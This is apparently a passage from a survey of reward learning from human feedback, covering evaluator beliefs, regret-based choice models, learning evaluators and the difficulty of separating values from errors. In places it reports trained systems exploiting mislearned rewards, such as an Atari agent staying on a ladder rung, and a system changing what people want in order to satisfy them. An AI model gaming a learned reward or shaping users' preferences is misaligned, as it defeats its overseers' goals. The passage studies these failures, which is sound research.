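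Each trajectory contains some amount of each feature, and the evaluator assigns a reward to each feature. The true return is found by multiplying each amount by its reward and adding the results. The evaluator's score is calculated the same way, with the same rewards, but uses the amounts they believe are present. This model also covers people who see everything but misjudge it, like an evaluator who overlooks an error in a proof.

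In one of the paper's examples, engineers try to find out what kind of stories a child likes. They know how much of each of four features a story contains, and the child gives each story a score.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

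If everything in story 2 were tripled, it would have as much non-linear storytelling as story 4 and one more unit of moral lessons, and it would score 3 instead of story 4's 4. A unit of moral lessons is therefore worth −1. The other rewards are then 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −2 for rule-breaking. The engineers can now predict the child's score for any story whose features they know.

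A belief model is *complete* if feedback on all the available views would leave no ambiguity about the returns. Lang and Forré proved that this holds whenever the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes they have seen. Applying the same weights to the evaluator's scores gives the trajectory's true return. Prior knowledge can make up for missing feedback. Without story 3, the engineers can learn nothing about scariness from the child's scores alone, but the scores would be enough if they already knew that a child's rewards for scariness and moral lessons are always equal and opposite.

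Completeness doesn't require the evaluator to be right every time. In another example, a person judges pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. If they never notice a flaw, their scores are compatible with any reward for flaws, including a positive one. Adding one piece in which they notice a flaw is enough to determine the reward.

Standard RLHF would learn the wrong reward from the same data. Suppose valid code is worth 4, a security flaw lowers its value by 10, and evaluators overlook nine flaws out of ten. They would then score nine flawed programs at 4 and one at −6. If the system is built on the assumption that evaluators notice every flaw, it will estimate an average penalty of only 1 per flaw. With information about which flaws they noticed, it could infer the full penalty of 10 from the single case. But the engineers would have to supply that information, and getting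 it may be as hard as finding the flaws.

### When evaluators choose instead of giving scores

The main part of *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* assumes that evaluators can report their scores as numbers. Its appendix on choices drops this assumption, which matters because choices reveal only the differences between scores.

If the child only chose between the four stories, the engineers could not tell the true scores from scores that are all 2 higher (−1, 3, 2 and 6), however many choices they observed. The higher scores would imply rewards of −4 for rule-breaking, 0 for non-linear storytelling, −1 for scariness and 3 for moral lessons. The engineers might therefore start writing moral tales for a child who dislikes them.

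Lang and Forré show that the unknown constant is harmless if the belief model is complete and *balanced*. In a balanced model, the feature amounts add up to the same total for every trajectory, and the believed amounts add up to the same total for every view. The model must also allow for an evaluator who gives every feature the same reward. Raising every score by a constant is then the same as raising the reward of every feature equally, which adds a constant to every return and leaves the best policy unchanged.

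The stories are not balanced, because the features of story 4 add up to 5 and those of each other story add up to 2. The original belief matrix avoids this problem if all trajectories have the same number of steps, since each step then counts as one feature. Balance is not always necessary, because adding a fifth story with only one unit of moral lessons would let the engineers work out all of the child's rewards from choices alone.

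### Models with different concepts from the evaluator's

Nobody has a list of the features a real evaluator cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when engineers could use a belief model with different features. They say that a model *covers* the true one if, for any rewards the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both the true returns and the evaluator's scores. They prove that a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true model, but that a complete covering model leads to the correct return function. To show that a model covers the true one, it is enough to find a linear formula that translates its features into the evaluator's, both for what really happened and for what the evaluator believes.

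A covering model is useful only if it is easier to specify than the evaluator's values. A model with "goodness" as its only feature could reproduce any evaluator's scores and returns, but the engineers could build it only if they knew how good every trajectory was.

The paper's more useful example is a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The hand moves or presses three times, and a press is worth 1 if the hand is over the button. The evaluator views the grid from one side and can tell left from right but not near from far. They see presses but not the commands that move the hand, and they consider every trajectory that fits what they saw equally likely. They think in terms of whether the hand and the button are in the same square, adjacent squares or diagonally opposite squares, and ignore the scene's orientation.

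The engineers' model instead has a feature for every exact combination of positions and action. It assumes that only presses can be rewarded, and that rotating or reflecting the scene doesn't change the reward. This model is complete and covers the evaluator's. In one of the evaluator's views, only diagonal presses are possible, so the score reveals their reward. A second view adds adjacent presses and a third adds presses over the button, which reveals the other two rewards.

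Without the assumption about rotations and reflections, the ambiguity returns. The engineers could add 1 to the reward for a press in one adjacent arrangement and subtract 1 for its mirror image. The evaluator can't tell the two apart and considers them equally likely, so the changes would cancel out in every score.

The engineers in this example did not need to share the evaluator's concepts, but they had to know exactly how likely the evaluator considered each trajectory. The paper also has no result for models that only nearly cover the true one, and those are probably the best that anyone could build for a real person.

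### Building a belief model from a neural network

Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, to supply the features. When the network reads a text or a recording, it represents it as a long list of numbers. Many human concepts correspond to linear patterns in these numbers. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to translate the numbers into features that people can interpret, and this is close to the translation that a covering model requires.

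The method has two steps. First, the engineers give the network what the evaluator saw and find a weight for each of the network's internal numbers so that the weighted sum predicts the evaluator's feedback. Then they give the network the full trajectory and use the same weights to estimate the true return. Ordinary reinforcement learning can use this estimate to train a policy.

The first step works only if the network has the evaluator's blind spots. If it notices a security flaw that the evaluator missed, the weights will treat their approval as approval of the flaw, as in standard RLHF. Lang and Forré suggest three ways to avoid this:

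- When the evaluator's only problem is missing information, the engineers can use an unmodified network and show it only what the evaluator saw.
- When the evaluator also lacks expertise, a prompt or further training could make the network interpret the material as a typical evaluator would.
- An earlier and less capable version of the same network might happen to miss the same things as the evaluator.

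The first suggestion is the most practical, since it is almost the same as ordinary RLHF. For the table-cleaning robot, the engineers would fit the reward model to pictures of the tabletop alone, then score the robot's attempts using the camera that shows the floor. The reward model could learn from dirty tabletops that evaluators dislike crumbs, and apply this to crumbs on the floor. This approach would fail if the network represented crumbs on the floor very differently from crumbs on the table, or if the evaluators never saw a dirty tabletop.

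The other two are much more speculative. A prompt may change what a network writes without changing its internal numbers. In some experiments, researchers could tell from these numbers that a statement was false even when the network wrote as if it were true. There is also some evidence in the other direction. When a network was trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments, its internal numbers also helped to predict people's brain activity. An earlier version of a network may be about as capable as a person overall but make quite different mistakes.

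The internal numbers are usually not balanced either, so the guarantee for balanced models does not apply to a reward fitted to choices. Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary and report no experiments. They suggest starting with simulated evaluators whose beliefs are known, which would test the two-step method but not the imitation of human blind spots.

### Finding out what real people believe

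All these methods need B, or a good substitute for it, because choices alone do not determine both the beliefs and the values. The log's apparent return of 7 could come from an evaluator who is 90% confident of success and values success at 10 and failure at −20, or from one who is 50% confident and values them at 10 and 4.

Engineers could get around this by first measuring beliefs on tasks where everyone knows the payoffs. If evaluators have been told that success is worth 10 and concealed failure −20, an apparent return of 7 implies that they are 90% confident of success. Researchers have calibrated β in a similar way, with a similar weakness. People may hold different beliefs about harder tasks for which nobody can state the payoffs.

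*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) is an early attempt to estimate beliefs from behaviour. It deals with people who misunderstand how a system responds to their controls. Their demonstrations are poor, but would be nearly ideal if the system worked as they believe. The method infers how each person thinks the controls work, then interprets their demonstrations as if the controls did work that way. A standard method learned the wrong rewards from such demonstrations, but learned accurate ones when it used the inferred beliefs.

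This is encouraging, but the problem is easier than inferring an evaluator's beliefs. Someone steering a vehicle makes a long series of decisions, each of which gives a clue about how they think the vehicle handles. An evaluator choosing between two logs makes only one decision, and their beliefs about what happened may be different for the next pair.

A system's own uncertainty is also easier to estimate than an evaluator's. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a system that cannot directly observe the true state of its environment, which might include the goals and mood of the person it is talking to. The system estimates the state using a learned model of how the environment changes, then infers rewards from these estimates and people's comparisons. The paper gives an upper limit on the error in the inferred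 reward. One part of this limit shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the part caused by errors in the learned model does not.

The guarantee requires the environment to forget its past quickly enough for errors not to build up. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

where κ_P is the smallest overlap between the futures that two different states can lead to under the same action, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between what two states can look like. With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, the left side is 0.5, and the average error in the estimated state never exceeds twice the limit for a single step. With 0.5 for both, it is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer applies. Many practical tasks would fail this test, because software that an assistant has installed normally stays installed.

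Even where the condition holds, the result does not help much with modelling human beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci can improve the system's model with more recordings of what it observed and did. But more recordings of a robot cleaning a table would still not show what an evaluator thinks has happened to the crumbs.

Beliefs can also change during a project. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in a human study that priming people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. Those beliefs were about what the agent will be able to do, not what it has already done, but beliefs about a silent log could be just as easy to influence. An evaluator who reads in the instructions that assistants often hide errors might go from 90% confidence in success to 50%. If the engineers could measure this shift, it would give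 them the second view they need to tell success from concealed failure. If they didn't notice it, they would keep using the old matrix, see the log's apparent return fall from 7 to −5, and conclude that the evaluator's values had changed.

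## Choices based on forecasts or on values still being learned

The belief matrix describes an evaluator's beliefs about what has already happened in a clip. Evaluators may also be unsure about what will happen next or what they like, so they can know exactly what happened and still have to guess how good it was. For example, someone who watches a chess program take a queen has seen the whole move, but the move is good only if it helps win the game, and the clip may end long before that.

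People find it hard to judge short clips, like those Christiano and colleagues used, without forecasting what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, note that the rewards learned from those clips partly predicted later rewards, which suggests that the contractors were judging what would happen after a clip ended as well as what it showed.

### Three accounts of what people judge

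In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure quickly, and each step reduces its reward by 1. Clip A shows one step to the left, and clip B shows two steps to the right. Two evaluators with the same goal can prefer different clips. One who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B. One who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, will prefer A because it looks like a shortcut.

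To put numbers on this, suppose an evaluator expects a further return of 6 after clip B. After clip A they expect 9 if they think the grid wraps around, and only 2 if they think the robot will have to turn round and come back. Researchers have proposed three scores that the evaluator might be comparing:

partial return = Σ r

regret = V\*(start) − (Σ r + V\*(end))

bootstrapped return = Σ r + V(end)

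Σ r is the total reward within the clip. V\*(x) is the highest expected return any policy could get from situation x onwards, and V(x) is the return the evaluator expects from x onwards, rightly or wrongly.

*Partial return* counts only the reward within the clip. *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work on learning from comparisons still assumes that people compare clips this way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed *regret*, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones, so evaluators prefer the clip with less regret. Marklund and Van Roy's *bootstrapped return* adds the evaluator's forecast of later reward to the reward within the clip. The table puts each score into the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 and assumes the evaluator forecasts the best return they think possible.

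| Score | Evaluator thinks the grid wraps around | Evaluator thinks it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | A −1, B −2: picks A 73% of the time | A −1, B −2: picks A 73% of the time |
| Regret | A 0, B 4: picks A 98% of the time | A 3, B 0: picks B 95% of the time |
| Bootstrapped return | A 8, B 4: picks A 98% of the time | A 1, B 4: picks B 95% of the time |

Partial return cannot explain why the two evaluators disagree, and it also leads to some odd predictions. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Only the second clip includes a penalty, for the scrape, so an evaluator who judged by partial return would prefer the first.

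Regret and bootstrapped return give the same percentages in the table because both clips start in the same cell. They can favour different clips when the starting points differ. Suppose the treasure is worth 10. One robot starts ten steps away and moves a step closer, and another starts two steps away and moves a step further off. The bootstrapped returns are 0 and 6, which favours the second robot because it is still much nearer the treasure. The regrets are 0 and 2, which favours the first robot because it moved in the right direction.

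Luck can also separate them. Where actions have uncertain results, Knox and colleagues define regret as

Σ (V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a))

where Q\*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a in situation s. A winning lottery ticket and a losing one then have the same regret, because buying them was the same decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how the question is put.

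### What judgments of regret would reveal

Evaluators who judge decisions can reveal information that evaluators who judge outcomes cannot. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble has an equal chance of winning 11 or losing 10. A perfectly consistent evaluator who goes by partial return ranks winning above the safe action and the safe action above losing. The ranking would be the same if the prize were only 9, so it doesn't show whether the gamble is worth taking. An evaluator who goes by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices based on regret always determine the best policies, with or without noise.

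They also found that choices based on partial return leave part of the reward undetermined, even when the choices are noisy. Suppose each step towards a goal has a reward of -1, and the task ends at the goal. Adding 2 to the reward of every step raises the partial return of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no choice between them changes. But each step now has a reward of 1, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. The basic theory avoids this problem because it adds its unknown constant to the return of a whole trajectory, which doesn't change which policy is best.

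Judging choices by regret requires the evaluator to recognise good decisions. Someone who can do that reliably is already close to knowing the best policy. Marklund and Van Roy object that people often want AI systems for decisions they cannot make well themselves.

### Fifty people and a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested partial return and regret on real choices. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and taught them a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants played the game before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. Removing people who had misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

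They fitted the scale of each model to part of the data and measured its prediction error on the rest. The error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, equivalent to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50% (as a geometric average). Regret did better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual choices well, partly because participants could answer "same" and no model can beat a guess on those answers.

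A more direct test held the difference in partial return constant and measured whether the clips improved or worsened the van's prospects. That change still correlated with people's choices, at 0.3 or more, so the participants were clearly looking ahead.

The regret model also needed less data. When the researchers split the choices into batches of roughly 18 to 91, learning with the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than learning with the partial return model. With batches of about 180 or more, both models always led to a near-optimal policy. Knox and colleagues had collected a second round of choices solely to improve the partial return model's performance. Without these choices, it did worse than moving at random.

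The participants knew every payoff in dollars, so the study tested whether people look ahead when they already know the rewards. The task made bad behaviour easy to spot and the best route hard to find, which makes the result for regret more impressive. But the main comparison left out bootstrapped return, so the study is better evidence that people forecast than that they judge by regret in particular.

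### When a system mistakes a forecast for a reward

A system that ignores people's forecasts will mistake the effect of those forecasts on choices for part of the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook more of them, but if she dislikes it and wants to be healthy, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream.

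Marklund and colleagues show that this confusion can steer a system away from the goal, even though it rewards the system for reaching promising positions. In their example, a system waits in a neutral state until it gets a chance to start a job. The job has a middle stage worth −1 and a final stage worth a lot, after which the system goes back to waiting. The system can also stay in the middle stage indefinitely.

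Suppose the chance of starting is 1% per step and the final stage is worth 20. Finishing every job then earns an average of 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward function gives the middle stage a reward of 1, because evaluators could see that it led to the final stage. Finishing every job then appears to earn 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle stage appears to earn 1. The trained system therefore stays in the middle stage and never finishes, so its true average is −1, the lowest possible.

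Comparing single steps produces an extreme form of this error. If two one-step clips start in the same situation and the reward depends only on the situation, both clips contain the same reward, which cancels out. An evaluator who judges by bootstrapped return then compares only forecasts. Marklund and colleagues proved that, given enough comparisons to link all the situations, a system that assumes partial return learns the forecast as its reward. With a 1% chance of starting, this leads to the worst possible policy whenever the final stage is worth more than about 1.01.

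Something similar happened when researchers trained a system on human feedback to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player has to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but the system learned to stay on the top rung and never leave. Marklund and colleagues expect trouble wherever large rewards are rare and the system can easily stay in a position that looks promising but earns no reward. They have proved this only for their three-stage example, and they concede that their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real tasks.

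*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people choose based on regret but the system assumes they choose based on partial return. In theory this mistake is harmless, because the best action in any situation has zero regret and every other action has more, so a system that treats low regret as reward gains nothing by choosing a worse action. But Marklund and colleagues report that systems trained on an approximate version of this reward did badly in a set of tasks that end at a goal.

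### Separating the goal from the forecast

Marklund and Van Roy solve this by learning the reward and the forecast together. In the treasure example, suppose an evaluator compares two clips that end in the same cell, one taking a direct route with a penalty of 1 and the other a detour with a penalty of 3. The evaluator expects the same future after both clips, so the forecasts cancel. With β = 1, they pick the direct route 88% of the time, which implies that the detour's penalty is larger by 2.

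Once the system has learned the penalty for each step, it can infer evaluators' forecasts from their choices between clips with different endings. The evaluator who picks A over B 98% of the time values A 4 more than B. Clip A's penalty is smaller by 1, so this evaluator must expect 3 more reward after A than after B. The evaluator who picks B 95% of the time values B 3 more than A, and so must expect 4 less reward after A than after B. The system can attribute their disagreement to their forecasts and infer the same goal for both.

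The general result, which Marklund and Van Roy call the Alignment Theorem, rests on two axioms:

- Some reward function expresses the evaluator's preferences between unending futures, including gambles between them.
- The evaluator has a way of imagining how any clip would continue. They prefer one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the first clip with its imagined continuation to the second clip with its own.

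Under the theorem, some combination of a reward function and a forecast reproduces all the evaluator's preferences between clips, and in any combination that does so, the reward function expresses the evaluator's true goal. This holds even if the imagined continuations are completely wrong, because they affect the learned reward only by adding the same constant to every step, which makes no difference when every future goes on forever.

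The system infers the evaluator's beliefs from the same choices that reveal the reward, which is a considerable advantage over having engineers supply a belief matrix. It can do this because the evaluator is right about what happened in each clip and wrong only about the future. Marklund and Van Roy do not cover evaluators who also miss part of the clip, such as someone who cannot see the crumbs on the floor.

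The second axiom also requires that, in the future the evaluator imagines, the long-run share of time spent in each situation does not depend on how the clip ended. This holds if the evaluator thinks any robot will eventually reach the treasure and stay there, but not if they see a robot fall down a shaft and expect it to stay there for good. The theorem therefore does not cover some of the mistakes that people would most want a system to avoid.

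Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when a system is wrong about which score people use. The table shows whether the system would still learn the right goal from unlimited choices, assuming it knows how the environment really works.

| What evaluators judge | System assumes partial return | System assumes regret | System assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
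| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, with any beliefs | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The safest assumption is that people choose by bootstrapped return, because it includes partial return as the special case in which every forecast is zero. But this assumption still fails when people choose by regret and hold false beliefs. An evaluator who wrongly thinks the grid wraps around will see no regret in stepping into the left wall, whatever happens in the clip, so the system learns to value walking into the wall. Knox and colleagues' results suggest that people may judge something like regret, so this case could matter in practice.

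A simulation tested how much data the method needs. Two simulated evaluators both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. The system learned the same reward function from each, but it needed about 15,000 choices, a large number for such a small grid, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned more slowly when the forecasts were larger relative to the rewards.

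Learning was faster when people compared clips that ended in the same place, because their forecasts of what would happen next cancelled out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly avoids the problem by comparing full trajectories with the same start and end. If each action has only one possible result, it then makes no difference whether people's choices are modeled by partial return or regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead proposes training people to follow whichever model the system assumes.

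Few real tasks offer such convenient pairs. Two chatbot answers may both be complete, but if one recommends an operation and the other recommends waiting, most of what matters to the patient happens after the text ends and differs between the two.

### Forecasts about a system's abilities

An evaluator's forecast depends partly on how competent they think the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. An evaluator who assumes the car will drive perfectly may therefore prefer that road, but if the trained car takes it and drives imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

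The paper therefore replaces the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy the evaluator imagines the system following. In its priming study, some participants first watched a video of a simulated car driving well, others watched it crash, and a third group saw neither video. All then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with one faster and one more cautious drive. The analysis included 46 people per group and used only the answers they were extremely confident about.

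People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. This is modest evidence that people who agree about what happened in a clip can still value it differently.

Simulations in the same paper suggest that accurate forecasts usually help. The researchers varied how often a robot made random moves near a cliff and how often the evaluator expected it to. In three of the four cases, the robot did best when the expectation was correct. The exception was a robot that made random moves 10% of the time, which did better if the evaluator expected none. When the robot made random moves half the time, an evaluator who expected none taught it to walk too close to the edge.

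Marklund and Van Roy's model can accommodate an evaluator who underestimates or overestimates the car, because it treats a forecast of clumsy driving like any other forecast. The system could still infer what the evaluator wants, but only if the evaluator's expectations of how the car will drive stay the same throughout. Evaluators who watch a system improve during training will presumably change their expectations.

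### People who do not yet know what they like

In the examples so far, people knew how much they would value the treasure once the robot reached it, but people often have to find out what they value by trying things. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone rearranging their desk to see what works, while a robot tries to learn their preferences from the layouts they choose. A robot that assumes they already know what they like will interpret every layout they try as a settled preference.

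Chan and colleagues model this as a *multi-armed bandit*, a standard problem in which each option, or arm, gives rewards with an unknown average. In every round, the person asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the person sees the reward. The robot sees the requests but not the rewards. The aim is to keep the total reward missed by not always pulling the best arm low.

If the person already knows the best arm and asks for it more often than any other, the robot can pull the arm they have requested most. Its expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail badly when the person is still learning. Suppose they know their usual layout works on 50% of days, and a new one would work on 80%. They try the new layout once, and it fails, which has a 20% chance of happening. If they always choose the layout with the best average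 so far, they will never try the new one again, and a robot that copies their most frequent choice will settle on the worse layout for good.

A lower β would not correct this, because the person's later choices all depend on one unlucky day.

Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can still help such a person, provided the person asks most often for the arm with the best average reward so far. The robot sets aside some rounds to try every arm, and makes these rounds rarer over time. In the other rounds, it pulls the arm the person has requested most. The person eventually sees enough of each arm to recognise the best one, and the average loss per round falls towards zero.

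People who learn badly on their own can be easy to help. Suppose a person asks for the same arm again after a success and switches at random after a failure. Alone, they keep returning to bad arms indefinitely. But the robot can infer exactly from each request whether the last pull succeeded, so it has as much information as if it had seen the rewards. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this person's average loss with a robot was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted strategy, which takes far more calculation.

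However, the robot needs a correct model of how the person learns. When it wrongly assumed that this person already knew the best arm, its help reduced their reward by about 2 points, whereas help based on the correct model raised it by almost 4. For every kind of learner in the simulations except one, help based on this assumption was worse than no help. Assuming the wrong kind of learning was usually less harmful, but it could still leave people worse off. All the learners were simulated strategies, so this work does not show which of them real people resemble.

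### Watching someone learn

A film recommender cannot always choose which films a user watches, and may only see what the user picks while still learning which genres they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an observer can infer from such choices, for two kinds of learner.

A *no-regret learner* is someone whose average loss per choice falls to zero over time, however they learn. An observer can find out what such a person likes best just by predicting that they will repeat their last choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these predictions is at most one unit more than the learner's own.

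But the observer cannot learn the rest of the reward function. Suppose a user watches only thrillers from the first day. They may love thrillers and hate all other films, or they may like everything equally. They lose nothing by watching thrillers in either case, so both explanations fit the assumption and the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that, because of cases like this, no method can guarantee that its average error about the rewards will shrink. This matters if the thrillers run out and the recommender has to predict the user's second choice.

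A *Boltzmann learner* chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to their current reward estimates, which approach the true rewards over time. They still sometimes choose lower-reward options, and how often they do so indicates how much the rewards differ. Suppose a user ends up watching thrillers 66.5% of the time, comedies 24.5% and documentaries 9%. With β = 1, the logarithms of the ratios between these percentages give thrillers a reward about 1 higher than comedies, and comedies about 1 higher than documentaries. Early choices distort the percentages, but their share of the total shrinks as choices accumulate.

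Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the observer's average error then falls towards zero. If the learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, 100 times as much data makes the bound on the observer's average error roughly ten times smaller. The bound is much looser when the person rarely picks some options. Similar results hold when choices lead from one situation to another, but the observer learns little about situations the person rarely visits.

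The second kind of learner therefore reveals more only under a stronger assumption, that they eventually know every reward exactly but keep choosing inferior options at the rate the formula predicts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption does not reflect people's limited ability to think things through. Their results are purely theoretical, and two of the guarantees they hope for, including one about matching the learner's choice probabilities, are still conjectures.

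### Values that people construct as they choose

Both models of learning assume that the reward exists before the person discovers it, which many psychologists doubt. Paul Slovic's 1995 paper *The construction of preference* describes two decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences while answering a question about them. A later book of the same name, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic, collects work on this idea.

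The main evidence comes from *preference reversals*, where people give opposite answers to the same question asked in two ways. In the classic case, people choose between a bet that will probably win a small amount and one that will probably win nothing but might win a lot. Many choose the safer bet, but when asked to name a selling price for each, many of the same people set a higher price for the riskier one. No reward function with a positive β makes both answers the more likely ones, because the safer bet would have to be worth both more and less than the riskier one.

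A person may have a real preference even if their answers reverse, because one of the questions may have distorted that preference, for example by drawing attention to the size of the prize. Reversals are still a problem for systems that combine choices with ratings or other feedback under a single reward function.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further and argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons for acting, so a number attached to each outcome leaves out much of what matters. People may also have values that they cannot compare on a common scale. Someone choosing between a career near their parents and a more useful one abroad may have no fixed amount of usefulness that would make up for the distance, and may not think there should be one.

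Someone who has not formed a view will still pick an option if they have to choose. The Boltzmann model cannot represent this person, because it treats a 50% split as proof that the options are equally good. Knox and colleagues let participants answer "can't tell" but excluded those answers from the analysis. This was reasonable in a game with stated payoffs, but for career choices it would remove the answers that show where a reward function does not apply.

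Defenders of reward learning can accept much of this criticism and still reply that many tasks are unlike choosing a career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that the approach suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values on one scale. For example, most people who want a clean table will accept a few streaks if the job gets done faster. If people give the same ranking whether they choose, rate or name a price, and however the question is worded, it matters little in practice whether they had that ranking before anyone asked. Designers can check this, and can treat any disagreement between methods as a sign that the learned reward depends on the question.

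This reply works less well for a general assistant, which may have to advise on the career as well as clean the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that such an assistant follow standards that suit its role and are agreed on by the people it affects, instead of maximising anyone's inferred reward.

It also becomes weaker when the system influences the preferences it is learning. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system judged only by how well it satisfies people's expressed preferences can succeed by changing what they want. Agreement between several ways of asking would not reveal this, because the system could have shifted all the answers together. Chan and colleagues' robot is supposed to show people desk layouts they would never have tried. If someone tries a standing desk at its suggestion and then chooses it every day, those choices would not show whether the robot helped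 them discover a taste or gave them a new one.

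## The view that choices alone cannot separate values from errors

The uncertainty about the standing desk is an example of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that anything a person does could reflect either what they value or a mistake in pursuing it, and that an observer cannot tell which from behaviour alone.

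They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. Applying it to R gives the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every possible situation:

p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more data would add nothing. The observer only has to infer p and R from π, but many different pairs of p and R produce the same π.

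### Opposite values, identical behaviour

Suppose someone always picks a spotless table over a streaky one. At least three explanations fit, and they call for different robots.

| What the person values | How they choose | What a robot serving those values would do |
|---|---|---|
| Spotless tables | They pick the best option | Remove the streaks |
| Streaky tables | They pick the worst option | Leave the streaks |
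| Neither | They follow a fixed rule: take the spotless one | Either |

An observer can construct such explanations for any behaviour. If every action the person takes has a reward of 1 and every other action has a reward of 0, the person is perfectly rational. If the actions they take have a reward of -1 instead, they are perfectly anti-rational, because they always choose the worst available action. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner ignores it and follows a fixed rule that produces the same actions.

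The Boltzmann model has the same ambiguity. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, β = 1 with A better by 1 explains the choices as well as β = −1 with A worse by 1. Reward learning normally rules out the second explanation by assuming that β is positive, which no choice data could confirm.

Without any such assumption, a system cannot rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem that for every policy, some reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, but the system cannot determine which. If it always picks the same one, it may lose 2 compared with the better option. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no policy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

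Watching the person in new environments does not help here, because π already includes the person's choices in every environment. It can resolve some other kinds of ambiguity about the reward, as with the designer who forgot about lava.

In a separate post, Armstrong applies this to changes in what someone wants. He describes a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider presses X, then switches to another. An observer who knows the machine's entire program could still see pressing X as like coercive brain surgery, like freeing someone from annoying social obligations, or like changing what gives them pleasure. Each interpretation implies different values.

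### Preferring the simplest explanation

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work for values. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

Suppose the shortest program for the true planner and reward is a million bits long. A few more instructions turn it into the fixed-rule explanation. They apply the planner p to the reward R, treat the result as a fixed rule, and set all rewards to zero. If those instructions take 100 bits, the fixed-rule explanation needs at most 1,000,100 bits, and fewer if the behaviour has a shorter description. Similar additions produce the perfectly rational and perfectly anti-rational explanations. Adding little more than two minus signs reverses the true pair,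 so that the person has the opposite values and pursues them backwards.

This shows that simplicity does not strongly favour the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also think that simplicity favours the wrong pairs. For that to hold, the true pair must be considerably more complex than the behaviour it explains, which they only conjecture. Their main reason is that a full account of someone's biases contains a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The true planner would have to specify the size of every such effect. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, so the behaviour alone may not contain this information.

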